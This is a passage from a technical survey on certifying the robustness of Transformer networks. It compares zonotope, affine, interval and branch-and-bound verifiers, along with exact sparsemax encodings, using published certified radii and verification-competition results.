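The work of Shi and colleagues contains three orders of propagation, and the two comparisons of DeepT with that work use different ones. This is why DeepT can show a 28-fold gain in average radius in one comparison, while Huang and colleagues remark that it is more efficient but gives no better verification results.

| Statement | Compared with | Precision of DeepT | Speed of DeepT |
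| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepT's abstract and repository | CROWN-BaF, the mixed order | Radii 28 times as large | "Scaling favorably" |
| *GaLileo* | CROWN-BaF, the mixed order | Higher | Slower |
| Huang and colleagues | Backward propagation | Not higher | Faster |

So the statements are compatible. In both precision and computing time, DeepT falls between the mixed order and a fully backward pass.

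None of the three statements gives a depth or a norm, but the 28-fold gain most likely comes from deep networks. On the small models of Shi and colleagues, the mixed order came within about 0.2% of the fully backward radius for all three norms. If DeepT had beaten the mixed order 28-fold on such models, it would have beaten the backward order by nearly as much, which Huang and colleagues deny. The gain must therefore come from networks where the mixed order falls much further short of the backward order, which is more likely in deep ones. The norm probably doesn't explain the gain, since changing it barely affected the gap between the two orders.

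The evidence is uneven, however. The remark by Huang and colleagues is one sentence in their review of related work, and their own experiments compare different planes on models of at most three layers, so the remark gives little information about how DeepT and a backward pass would compare at 12 layers, if the backward pass could run at all. A ratio of 28 also doesn't mean DeepT's radii are large, because the ratio grows as the baseline's radius shrinks towards zero.

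### When to use a zonotope

Affine bounds are the better choice for a shallow network and a single margin. A backward pass is practical in that case, the upper and lower lines can have different slopes, and gradient descent can tune both lines for that margin.

Zonotopes suit deep networks, where a backward pass from every sub-layer takes too long and the mixed order gives loose bounds. They also suit problems with many outputs, because one forward pass expresses all the scores in the same noise terms. The nine margins of a ten-class problem then take only nine subtractions. Zonotopes also work well for perturbations with few degrees of freedom, such as the segment between two synonyms, because the zonotope then starts with few noise terms.

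Affine methods have improved since DeepT appeared, which weakens the case for zonotopes somewhat. *DROWN* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) carries two sets of affine bounds through the network. For every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, one set uses a lower line of slope 0 and the other uses slope 1. At each neuron, the method keeps the tighter of the two ranges. On Transformers, this gave certified radii up to 4.68 times those of its affine baseline in about twice the time. This figure isn't comparable with DeepT's 28, because 4.68 is the largest gain and 28 is a gain in averages, and the networks may differ. Where time allows, running both kinds of verifier is safer than choosing one.

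### Zonotopes with equations and products

Zonotope research on attention in 2025 and 2026 has mostly focused on making the sets more expressive and has not yet produced a replacement for DeepT on sentence classifiers.

Winninger and colleagues work with hybrid constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations between noise terms and also allow terms that can only be −1 or 1. These sets can represent a ReLU exactly. The equations can also express the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose p₁ = 0.5 + 0.4η₁ and p₂ = 0.5 + 0.4η₂, with the equation η₁ + η₂ = 0. Without the equation, the lower bound on p₁ + 2p₂ is 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.3. With it, the verifier can subtract any multiple λ of η₁ + η₂ from the expression without changing its value, which gives the bound

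1.5 − |0.4 − λ| − |0.8 − λ|.

At λ = 0.5 the bound is 1.1, the true minimum. Every λ gives a sound bound, so gradient descent can search for a good λ without an exact solver, which would take exponential time. However, this bound treats each two-valued term as if it could take any value between −1 and 1, which loses much of the precision those terms provide. Sparse storage cut the memory for 1,000 neurons and 1,000 noise terms from about 10 GB to 300 MB, but Winninger and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet usable for large language models.

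Polynomial zonotopes keep products of noise terms without relaxing them, so the score difference in the two-token example stays x² − x. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a constrained version to keep the products of queries and keys exact, and adds independent noise terms for softmax and layer normalisation. Its synthetic tests use a four-layer encoder and a two-layer encoder with four tokens and 1,218 parameters. Propagating the sets layer by layer breaks down as depth grows. The version for several layers estimates a remainder by sampling, so its results are not strict proofs.

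*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) includes a proof for its softmax step. It writes each attention weight as a sigmoid of a log-sum-exp, so it only has to bound functions of a single input. All the weights share the same noise terms, so the bound on the difference between two weights accounts for one falling as the other rises. The paper states that softmax had no earlier sound treatment of this kind, but DeepT had already provided one. The Chebyshev method is for networks that control physical systems, and it would need tests on language models to show whether the polynomials stay small enough for sentences of ordinary length.

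## How much tighter than intervals the bounds are, and how far they fall short of attacks

Shi and colleagues published the main comparison of interval propagation with affine bounds on Transformers in 2020. They tested only small networks, but they ran both methods on the same sentences and compared both with the nearest word that changes the prediction.

The networks have one, two or three layers and classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews and of film-review excerpts from SST. Their accuracy barely changes with depth, staying near 91.5% on Yelp and between 83.2% and 83.9% on SST. For each network, Shi and colleagues drew ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 tokens, perturbed one position at a time, and searched for the largest radius each method could certify. Their affine method uses fixed planes and the mixed order of propagation.

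### The gap to intervals

These are the average certified radii for ℓ₂ perturbations of one word:

| Network | Intervals | Affine bounds | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp, 1 layer | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1,600 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 680,000 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 100 million |
| SST, 1 layer | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 1,700 |
| SST, 2 layers | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 830,000 |
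| SST, 3 layers | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 260 million |

Adding a second layer shrinks the interval radius by a factor of 1,400 on Yelp and 710 on SST. Adding a third shrinks it by a further factor of 310 on Yelp and 570 on SST. The affine radius never shrinks by more than a factor of 3.2 with either added layer.

Losses of this size are unsurprising. A single linear layer of 256 neurons widens the intervals about 13-fold in the random networks of Krukowski and colleagues, and the path through the values in an encoder layer includes four linear maps.

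A single softmax probably accounts for little of the gap between intervals and linear bounds. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* takes three scores, 1.5, 0 and −1, and computes how far each can move before the first may stop being the largest. The exact answer is 0.75, where the top two scores can meet. Intervals certify 0.456, while two linear bounds certify 0.576 and 0.614, only 26% and 35% more.

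The interval radii for three layers are too small to be useful. In single precision, numbers above about 0.008 are more than 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so for a coordinate of that size the certified set contains no other value the computer can represent.

### Why the interval radius ignores the norm

Shi and colleagues list the same interval radius for ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ because their interval method starts from the ball's bounding box. That box is the same for all three norms, since any one coordinate can move by up to ε in either direction within a ball of radius ε. The affine method keeps the shape of the ball until the dual-norm step at the end.

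With 256 coordinates, the corners of the box lie 16ε from the centre in ℓ₂ distance, so the interval method has to cover many inputs that the ℓ₂ ball excludes. For ℓ∞, the ball and the box are identical, and the comparison shows only what each method loses inside the network. The ratios of affine to interval radii on Yelp are:

| Layers | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,800 | 1,600 | 140 |
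| 2 | 2.3 million | 680,000 | 59,000 |
| 3 | 400 million | 100 million | 8 million |

The ℓ₂ ratio is about 11 or 12 times the ℓ∞ ratio at every depth. This extra advantage comes from the shape of the ball. An interval method could recover some of it by applying the dual-norm step to the first linear maps, but it would gain this only once. The ratios grow with depth at much the same rate for all three norms.

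### Two perturbed positions

Shi and colleagues also perturbed two positions at once, with ℓ₂ balls and sentences of at most 16 tokens. A 16-token sentence has 120 pairs of positions. The average radii are:

| Layers | Yelp, intervals | Yelp, affine | SST, intervals | SST, affine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.290 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.229 |
| 2 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.078 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 |
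| 3 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.035 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.083 |

With two words perturbed, the affine radii are between 47% and 60% of those for one. If the margin were linear and both words had equal influence, the radius would halve, so the affine method seems to lose little extra tightness here. This comparison is rough, though, because the sentences are shorter than in the one-word test. The ratios of affine to interval radii hardly change, and on Yelp they are about 2,400, 910,000 and 80 million.

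All these figures are averages over word positions. If an attacker can choose which word to change, the smallest radius in each sentence is what matters. For one perturbed word on the three-layer Yelp network, that smallest radius averages 0.042, compared with 0.072 over all positions.

### The gap to the nearest word that changes the label

Even when affine bounds certify a much larger radius than intervals do, that radius may still be far below the true one. To get an upper limit on the true radius, Shi and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary at the perturbed position and kept the closest one that changed the predicted label. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, this takes 10,000 runs of the network for each position and 100 million for each pair of positions, so they did it only for single words.

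The last three columns give the average affine radius as a share of the average distance to that word:

| Network | ℓ₂ distance to the word | Share, ℓ₁ | Share, ℓ₂ | Share, ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp, 1 layer | 1.005 | 13% | 48% | 27% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 1.103 | 3% | 14% | 8% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 1.090 | 2% | 7% | 3% |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.658 | 30% | 69% | 32% |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.628 | 24% | 50% | 23% |
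| SST, 3 layers | 0.590 | 13% | 29% | 13% |

The true radius lies somewhere between the certified radius and the distance found by the attack, so a share of 7% doesn't mean that the certificate misses 93% of the true radius. Both numbers can be far from the true radius, because the certificate may be loose, and a point that changes the label but matches no text may lie much closer than any word.

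Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the label changes wherever the first one rises by more than 1. The true radius is 1. If the nearest word past that line is shifted by (1.1, 2), it is at an ℓ₂ distance of 2.28, and even an exact verifier would certify only 44% of that distance. In 256 dimensions, words fill far less of the space, so this gap could be much larger.

It probably also explains why the ℓ₁ shares are less than half the ℓ₂ shares in every row. The most damaging ℓ₁ perturbation of an affine function moves a single coordinate, but word vectors differ in nearly every coordinate. On the one-layer Yelp network, the average ℓ₁ distance to the nearest such word is about 14 times the average ℓ₂ distance, and the ratio for a single vector can't exceed 16. The ℓ₁ upper limits are therefore probably very loose, and the ℓ₂ column is the most informative.

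The distance to the word barely changes with depth, so nearly all of the fall from 48% to 7% comes from a shrinking certified radius. The radius probably shrinks because the bounds get looser, but a deeper network could also be more sensitive in directions that don't lead to any word, which trying words would not reveal. A gradient attack that can use any point in the ball would give a better upper limit on the true robust radius.

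Xie and Alanwar measure the tightness of interval propagation without using words or an attack. For a small ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε, they divide the margin lost under interval propagation by ε times the ℓ₁ norm of the margin's gradient. As ε shrinks, a ratio near 1 means the bound is almost tight. They apply this to recurrent and state-space models, but the same calculation would work for a Transformer.

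Some evidence suggests that the affine radii reflect the network and not just the bounding method. In each of 100 SST sentences, Shi and colleagues picked the word with the largest certified radius, relative to the length of its embedding, as the least important. Human sentiment labels for these words were on average 0.01 from neutral, on a scale where the maximum is 2. The average was 0.24 for words picked by the distance to the nearest label-changing word and 0.40 for words picked by gradients. The test used a one-layer network, where the bounds are tightest.

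Shi and colleagues consider the gaps reasonable because in earlier work on feedforward networks, the upper limits were about ten times the certified radii. The gap for Transformers is no larger than that in 13 of the 18 combinations of dataset, depth and norm. The other five are all Yelp networks with two or three layers. The claim is therefore fair for shallow networks, but the trend with depth is discouraging for larger ones.

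### How far these numbers can be trusted

Ten sentences per network is a small sample. It is more than enough to show that a ratio of 1,600 or more is real, but the exact shares are less certain. The shares also vary greatly with the dataset, from 7% for one three-layer network to 29% for the other.

The comparison puts intervals at a disadvantage because Shi and colleagues used ordinary training for the networks. A different kind of training can make a network much easier to bound, as with ARC-Tran, where it raised certified accuracy from 9% to 65%. The ratio of 100 million therefore applies to ordinarily trained networks, not to the two methods in general.

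The affine method also has better versions now. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* points out that the 2020 bounds did not require attention weights to sum to 1. But tuning the planes raised average ℓ₂ radii by at most 9% in the tests of Huang and colleagues. That can't close much of a gap as wide as the one on the three-layer Yelp network, where the two limits differ by a factor of 15.

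All the networks above also omit the division by the standard deviation in layer normalisation. With that division restored, the average certified ℓ₂ radius on the one-layer Yelp network drops from 0.483 to 0.019. The distance to the nearest word that changes the label rises from 1.005 to 15.384, so the radius falls from 48% of that distance to about 0.1%. The distance probably grows because normalisation right after the embedding layer cancels the overall size of the vectors, so training can make them larger.

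Radii therefore have no common unit, and comparing them across papers can mislead. Huang and colleagues ran the fixed planes of Shi and colleagues on their own Yelp networks and got these average ℓ₂ radii:

| Layers | Original networks | Networks of Huang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.483 | 0.3065 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.2109 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.1300 |

Liu and colleagues' tuned planes reached a radius of 0.1415 on three-layer networks, an 8.8% gain over the baseline on the same networks. The radius is about twice the 0.072 reported in 2020, but the two figures aren't comparable because Liu and colleagues use wider networks and ℓ₁ balls. Their main plots also rescale the baseline radii to run from 0 to 1, so only the ratios within their paper are useful.

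### Newer measurements

Xu and colleagues later found a similarly large gap for synonym substitutions. The most relevant measurement from 2026 is in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, which covers larger networks but certifies a different property, namely that the position receiving the most attention stays the same when all tokens vary within an ℓ∞ ball.

The table gives the percentage of cases that each method certified. The attack column gives the percentage of cases in which random samples and a gradient attack failed to change the top position, so no sound method can certify a higher percentage.

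| Network and layer | ε | Attack failed | Polynomial zonotopes | CROWN | Intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, first layer | 0.02 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 51.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 43.5 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 78.1 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 90.9 | 41.1 | 0.8 | 10.7 |

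In the first row, unlike in the word test, the effect of loose bounds can be measured separately. The polynomial-zonotope proof and the attack both give 85.0%, so that is the true rate. CROWN falls short of it by 12.5 percentage points and intervals by 27.5, entirely because their bounds are loose. In the second-layer rows, the polynomial-zonotope results rely on a remainder estimated by sampling, so they are only an indication of the true rate.

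On BERT-tiny, CROWN certifies about 13 times as many cases as intervals. On GPT-2, intervals certify more cases than CROWN, which certifies almost nothing in the second layer of the small version. The paper attributes this to CROWN's backward pass through softmax, which gives extremely loose bounds at that width. Affine bounds are not always tighter than intervals, as we also saw with the plane L₁ on x², so it is worth computing both.

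The size of the perturbation matters as well. The same paper reports the average width of the output bounds after two layers of a small synthetic network, for five inputs:

| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 63.8 | 72.1 | 76.1 | 76.5 |
| Polynomial zonotopes, no extra constraints | 0.88 | 7.6 | 127.5 | 2,767 |

At ε = 0.01, the interval bounds are 72 times as wide as the zonotope bounds, but at ε = 0.1 they are 36 times narrower. As ε grows, the interval widths level off while the zonotopes' relaxation errors keep increasing. Affine bounds have a similar weakness on wide ranges.

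Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also ran attacks on their randomly generated attention problems. At ε = 0.02, the lowest margin their attack found averages 0.254 with 4 positions and 0.011 with 128, while the average certified bounds are all negative. Using the exact minimum over the score box instead of the log-sum-exp bounds closes 13% of the gap between certificate and attack with 4 positions and 20% with 128. The rest of the gap must come from the other steps or from attacks that missed the worst input.

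Recent tests of affine methods on vision Transformers leave out intervals. The benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 verification competition uses shallow, narrow networks, trained mostly on adversarial examples. Its designers removed every image for which a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts found a violation, and every image that a basic CROWN-like method could easily verify. The remaining images are those that the attack did not break and the basic method could not easily verify, so success rates mainly measure how much a verifier improves on plain affine bounds.

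## When the first bound fails: splitting the problem or solving it exactly

A negative lower bound on the margin doesn't show whether the network is robust, so the next step is to search for an input in the perturbation set that changes the prediction. One such input proves that the network is not robust, and searching for it takes far less time than refining a proof. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the set and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. If the step leaves the set, the attack moves back to the nearest point inside, and then it repeats. PGD can get stuck in a local minimum, so people normally run it from many starting points.

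In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a verifier, NNV, that first tries a fixed number of sample inputs. If none violates the property, NNV computes loose bounds, then tighter ones, and finally attempts an exact computation where the network allows it.

Tuning the planes or adding a better softmax bound is a sensible first refinement for a Transformer, because it leaves only one problem to solve. If the bound is still negative, the verifier can split the problem.

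### One split on a ReLU

The two-neuron network from the first section shows why splitting works. At ε = 2, its affine bound on the margin was −2, or −0.5 with the best slope, although the true minimum is 1. The margin is ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 2, with z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂. Consider the two possible signs of z₂ separately:

- If z₂ ≤ 0, then ReLU(z₂) = 0. Since ReLU(z₁) is never negative, the margin is at least 2.
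- If z₂ ≥ 0, then ReLU(z₂) = z₂. With the lower line ReLU(z₁) ≥ z₁, the margin is at least z₁ − z₂ + 2 = x₁ + 2, which is at least 1 because x₁ ≥ −1.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, so the margin is at least 1 everywhere, and 1 is the exact minimum. Neither case uses the upper line for ReLU(z₂), which had caused most of the looseness.

Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier bounds each piece separately, discards the pieces with a positive bound, and splits the others again. When no pieces are left, it has a proof. For a ReLU network, the splitting must end, though it may take far too long.

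### Splitting the two-token example

In the two-token example, softmax depends on the score difference s₁ − s₂ = x² − x, with x in [−1, 1]. Splitting the range of x at 0 shrinks the ranges of both the query and the key, because both equal x, so the product planes cover a smaller rectangle in each half.

| Range of x | True range of s₁ − s₂ | Intervals | Fixed planes | Best mixture of planes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
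| [−1, 1] | [−0.25, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−4, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| [0, 1] | [−0.25, 0] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] | [−0.5, 0] |
| Both halves combined | [−0.25, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] | [−0.5, 2] |

On the left half, intervals are exact. They can no longer pair a query of 1 with a key of −1, which produced the impossible score x·x = −1. On the right half, they still combine x² = 0 with x = 1. The best mixture of planes improves its bound there from −1 to −0.5. Cutting the right half again at ½ makes the planes' bound exact, because one of the standard lower planes on each new piece is x² ≥ x − ¼, the tangent to the parabola at the point where the difference is smallest.

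One split can be enough to certify a property. With a margin of 1.5 − output, the true minimum is 0.5, but interval propagation with softmax rewritten gave a lower bound of −0.262, which is too loose to prove that the margin is positive. After the split, the output on the left half is at most 0.5, so the margin there is at least 1. On the right half, both attention weights are at most 0.731, so the output is at most 1.462 and the margin is at least 0.038. Both lower bounds are positive, so interval propagation now proves the property, even though it is the loosest method in the comparison.

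The same split also raises the lower bound found by minimizing softmax exactly over the score box. If the values are 1 and 0, the output is p₁, and the bound rises from 0.119 to 0.269. The true minimum is 0.438. The bound improves because the smaller boxes exclude some score combinations that no input produces.

Splitting the input works so well here because the example has only one input coordinate. A perturbed word in the main models of the 2020 experiments has 256 coordinates, and halving the range of each once would produce 2²⁵⁶ pieces, or about 10⁷⁷. Verifiers for such networks therefore usually split the ranges of neurons inside the network instead.

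### Branch and bound beyond ReLU

Most work on branch and bound for neural networks has dealt with ReLUs, where the split point is always 0 and each half is linear. GenBaB, by Shi, Jin and colleagues, extends branch and bound to any network for which a verifier can compute affine bounds. It treats the exponentials and the division in softmax as separate operations, and it can split the range of any neuron that enters one of them.

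The procedure has five steps:

1. Run ordinary bound propagation. If the bound on the margin is positive, stop.
2. Otherwise, start a pool of subproblems with the whole problem as its only member. Each subproblem is a list of ranges for the neurons.
3. Take a subproblem from the pool, choose a neuron with range [l, u] and a split point p, and create two subproblems with the ranges [l, p] and [p, u].
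4. Bound the margin in each. Discard a subproblem if its bound is positive, and return it to the pool otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the pool is empty or time runs out.

A GPU can process many subproblems at once.

When the verifier splits a hidden neuron z at a point p, it doesn't directly learn which inputs belong to which half. It uses the constraint on z by adding a penalty term to the bound. In the half where z ≤ p, it can add β(z − p) to any lower bound on the margin, for any β ≥ 0, and the bound stays sound because this term is never positive there. As the verifier propagates the bound back to the input, the added term contributes coefficients that may cancel others. Gradient descent can tune β together with the slopes.

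GenBaB chooses which neuron to split rather than which operation, because one neuron can feed several operations. In attention, for example, each query coordinate is multiplied by the matching key coordinate at every position, so splitting one query coordinate in a 30-word sentence narrows the rectangles of 30 products.

An exponential or a product stays nonlinear wherever it is split, so there is no obvious split point. Shi, Jin and colleagues add the areas between the upper and lower lines on both sides of each candidate point and choose the point with the smallest total. For a function of two inputs, they use the volume between the planes.

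On [−3, 3], the exponential can be bounded above by its chord and below by its tangent at the midpoint. Without the adjustment that keeps the lower line positive, the area between these lines is 54.4. Cutting the interval at 0 reduces the total area to 19.1, while cutting it at 1.25 reduces it to 11.7. The best cut is to the right of the middle because the exponential bends most there. For a single product, the volume between the bounding planes is proportional to the square of the rectangle's area, so the best place to cut is always the midpoint, and one cut there halves the total volume.

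Solving this small problem at every split would take too long, so GenBaB solves it in advance for a grid of ranges between −5 and 5 and stores the answers in a table. The grid's step size is 0.01 for functions of one input and 0.1 for functions of two. During verification, GenBaB looks up the closest stored range. Building the table for a vision Transformer took 746 seconds, but this happens only once per network.

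**Choosing the neuron.** The best neuron to split is the one that raises the bound on the margin most. Computing that bound for every candidate would take thousands of backward passes, so the verifier estimates it. An older rule for ReLU networks stops the backward pass just before the candidate neuron and ignores the remaining coefficients. GenBaB instead saves the affine bounds that the initial verification computed for every neuron in terms of the input. For each candidate, it recomputes only the lines or planes that depend on that neuron, which gives a bound of the form Az + c. It then replaces z with the saved affine bound and takes the minimum over the perturbation set.

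The choice of neuron matters more than the choice of split point in most of the published tests. These are the numbers of images verified, out of 100 hard ones, for feedforward networks on CIFAR-10:

| Activation and size | No splitting | Older rule, cut at midpoint | New rule, cut at midpoint | New rule and table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
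| GeLU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GeLU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Transformers often use GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. On the largest GeLU network, the new rule and the table together do no better than the older rule.

GenBaB gives up some precision to save time. After a split, it updates the range of the split neuron but leaves all other neurons' ranges unchanged. In the two-token example, halving x also shrank the score ranges, but GenBaB would not use this to tighten the ranges in later layers. The α,β-CROWN team addressed this in 2025 with Clip-and-Verify, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as tightening intermediate ranges during the search.

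Splitting is also not guaranteed to end. Each split reduces the error in bounding an exponential or a product but doesn't remove it, so if the true minimum margin is exactly zero, some piece can keep a negative bound forever.

### Results on vision Transformers

Shi, Jin and colleagues tested GenBaB on four small vision Transformers with one or two layers, trained on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. Each pixel value could change by up to 1/255, and each image had a time limit of 300 seconds. They first removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those that PGD could break. The table shows how many of the remaining images each method verified.

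| Layers, heads | Images | DeepT | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| Total | 300 | 2 | 22 | 235 | 242 |

Splitting raises the total from 22 to 242 out of 300, a far larger gain than tuned planes or better softmax bounds have produced on their own. DeepT, the zonotope method, has near-zero results partly because the filtering removed any image that both DeepT and CROWN could verify.

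Splitting only the ReLUs in the feedforward parts verifies 235 images (fifth column), so also splitting products, exponentials and divisions adds surprisingly little, just seven images. One possible reason is that attention contributes little of the looseness at such a small ε. Another is that a ReLU split removes the error of one neuron completely, whereas a split inside attention only reduces it, so ReLU splits achieve more within the time limit. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

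A second test used the three MNIST attention networks from the work on convex softmax bounds, with 500 images and ε = 0.02:

| Network | Convex softmax bounds | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | GenBaB | Not broken by PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Big | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

On the medium network, splitting closes about three-quarters of the gap between the unsplit bound and the attack, but on the big network it closes less than a fifth. The convex softmax bounds also beat unsplit α,β-CROWN on the big network, which suggests that softmax is a larger source of error there. Splitting doesn't depend on which relaxation the verifier uses, so those bounds could be used inside each piece, which might work better than either method alone.

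### When splitting is a poor use of time

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared branch and bound in α,β-CROWN with Vertex-Softmax, their method for computing the exact minimum over the score box, on small attention blocks with four tokens. They ran 24 trials per setting and gave branch and bound 600 seconds per trial.

| Setting | Method | Certified | Seconds per trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
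| 16 coordinates, ε = 0.05 | α-CROWN | 12 of 24 | 1.5 |
| | Branch and bound | 12 of 24 | 268 |
| | Vertex-Softmax | 15 of 24 | 0.03 |
| 32 coordinates, ε = 0.03 | α-CROWN | 6 of 24 | 1.8 |
| | Branch and bound | 7 of 24 | 395 |
| | Vertex-Softmax | 12 of 24 | 0.04 |

Branch and bound took roughly 8,000 to 11,000 times as long as Vertex-Softmax and certified fewer cases. It barely improved on α-CROWN, which doesn't split the problem. Of the 29 trials that branch and bound failed to certify, 25 ended without an answer and four with an error, such as running out of memory.

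These results look very different from the jump from 22 to 242 on vision Transformers. If most of that jump came from splitting ReLUs, the difference would make sense, because a block that consists mainly of attention would benefit much less. The medium MNIST network is some evidence against this, since splitting helped a good deal there, but Shi, Jin and colleagues don't break that gain down by type of neuron. Also, 24 trials per setting are too few to show much about attention in general. Either way, Vertex-Softmax is worth trying before a ten-minute search, since it takes a few hundredths of a second on blocks that are mainly attention.

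### Solving the problem exactly

An exact encoding replaces the bounds with a description of the network as an optimisation problem for a general-purpose solver. For ReLU networks, this takes only linear constraints and one binary variable per ReLU for the sign of its input. Attention also multiplies variables together. Some solvers accept these products as quadratic constraints, which makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. Softmax doesn't fit this form, because no finite set of linear and quadratic constraints with binary variables describes an exponential exactly.

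Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, therefore verify Transformers that use sparsemax in place of softmax. Sparsemax also turns scores into nonnegative weights that sum to 1, but it does so by subtracting a threshold τ from every score and setting negative results to zero:

pᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0).

Let k be the largest number for which 1 + k·s₍ₖ₎ exceeds the sum of the top k scores, where s₍ₖ₎ is the kth-highest score. Then τ is that sum minus 1, divided by k. For the scores 1, 0.6 and −0.5, k is 2, so τ = (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12.

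Each step of this calculation can be written in the solver's format. A matrix of binary variables, with a single 1 in each row and column, represents the sorting. Another binary variable for each k records whether the test succeeds. The definition of τ becomes the quadratic constraint τ·k = (sum of the top k scores) − 1.

Sorting makes the encoding large. A row of ten scores needs 10 × 10 binary variables for the order and ten more for the tests. The network that Liao and colleagues verify has two heads and ten positions, so its 20 rows use 2,200 of the roughly 2,500 binary variables in the problem. By the same count, one layer with four heads and 30 words would need about 112,000.

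The solver minimises the distance from the original input to an input that changes the prediction. If it finishes, the minimum distance is the true robust radius, so there is no need for a binary search and no gap between the certified radius and the closest attack.

### Two steps that shorten the search

Liao and colleagues add two preprocessing steps, since the plain encoding is slow even at this size.

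The first gives the solver a narrow range for each attention weight, computed at the same two corners of the score box as for softmax. These ranges were usually about a tenth as wide as [0, 1], so the solver could rule out many combinations early.

The second has the solver search the ball for a violation in shells, starting within a small distance of the original input and moving outward to ε. Inputs that change the prediction often lie close to the original, and every variable has a narrow range in the inner shells. If time runs out, the shells already proven free of violations still give a certified radius.

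The test application is a lane departure warning system. From ten time steps of 14 measurements each, such as speed and distance to the lane centre, the network predicts whether a car will leave its lane within the next second, and in which direction. These are the average solving times for five samples:

| Preprocessing | Average time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2,367 s |
| Ordinary interval bounds | 1,704 s |
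| Interval bounds including sparsemax | 950 s |
| Shells of width 0.005 | 278 s |
| Sparsemax bounds and shells of width 0.01 | 223 s |

The combined speedup is about tenfold. It may be larger, because without preprocessing the solver hit a limit of about one hour on at least one sample. Five samples are too few to tell whether the difference between 223 and 278 seconds is real. With a shell width of 0.001, the average with sparsemax bounds rises to 853 seconds.

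The network has one layer and about 1,600 neurons. Each head has four coordinates, and layer normalisation omits the division by the standard deviation. Only the last of the ten time steps can change. This problem is tiny even by the standards of Transformer verification, so four minutes per input is a long time.

When bounds give one network a smaller certified radius than another, it may be less robust or merely harder to bound. Exact results remove this ambiguity, and Liao and colleagues used them to compare Transformers with ordinary feedforward networks of similar size. They trained five networks of each kind and tested each on 20 inputs with an ℓ₁ radius of 0.01. The feedforward networks were robust in all 100 cases and the Transformers in only 69, although the Transformers were generally more accurate on this task. The comparison covers only sparsemax networks on one small dataset,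 so it is weak evidence about larger models.

### Attention in the verification competition

The competition tests these tools more broadly. Three of its 25 benchmarks in 2025 include vision Transformers, according to Kaulen and colleagues. cGAN checks whether an image generator places an obstacle at the requested distance, and LinearizeNN checks a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. ViT is an ordinary robustness benchmark on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance.

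| Benchmark | Inputs that vary | Instances | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cGAN | 5 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ViT | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 83 | 67 |

The first two benchmarks are easy mainly because so few inputs vary, which makes it practical to split the input itself. On LinearizeNN, even SobolBox, which samples inputs without proving anything, gave the right answer every time. The cGAN results mix vision Transformers with convolutional networks, so they don't show how the tools did on attention alone.

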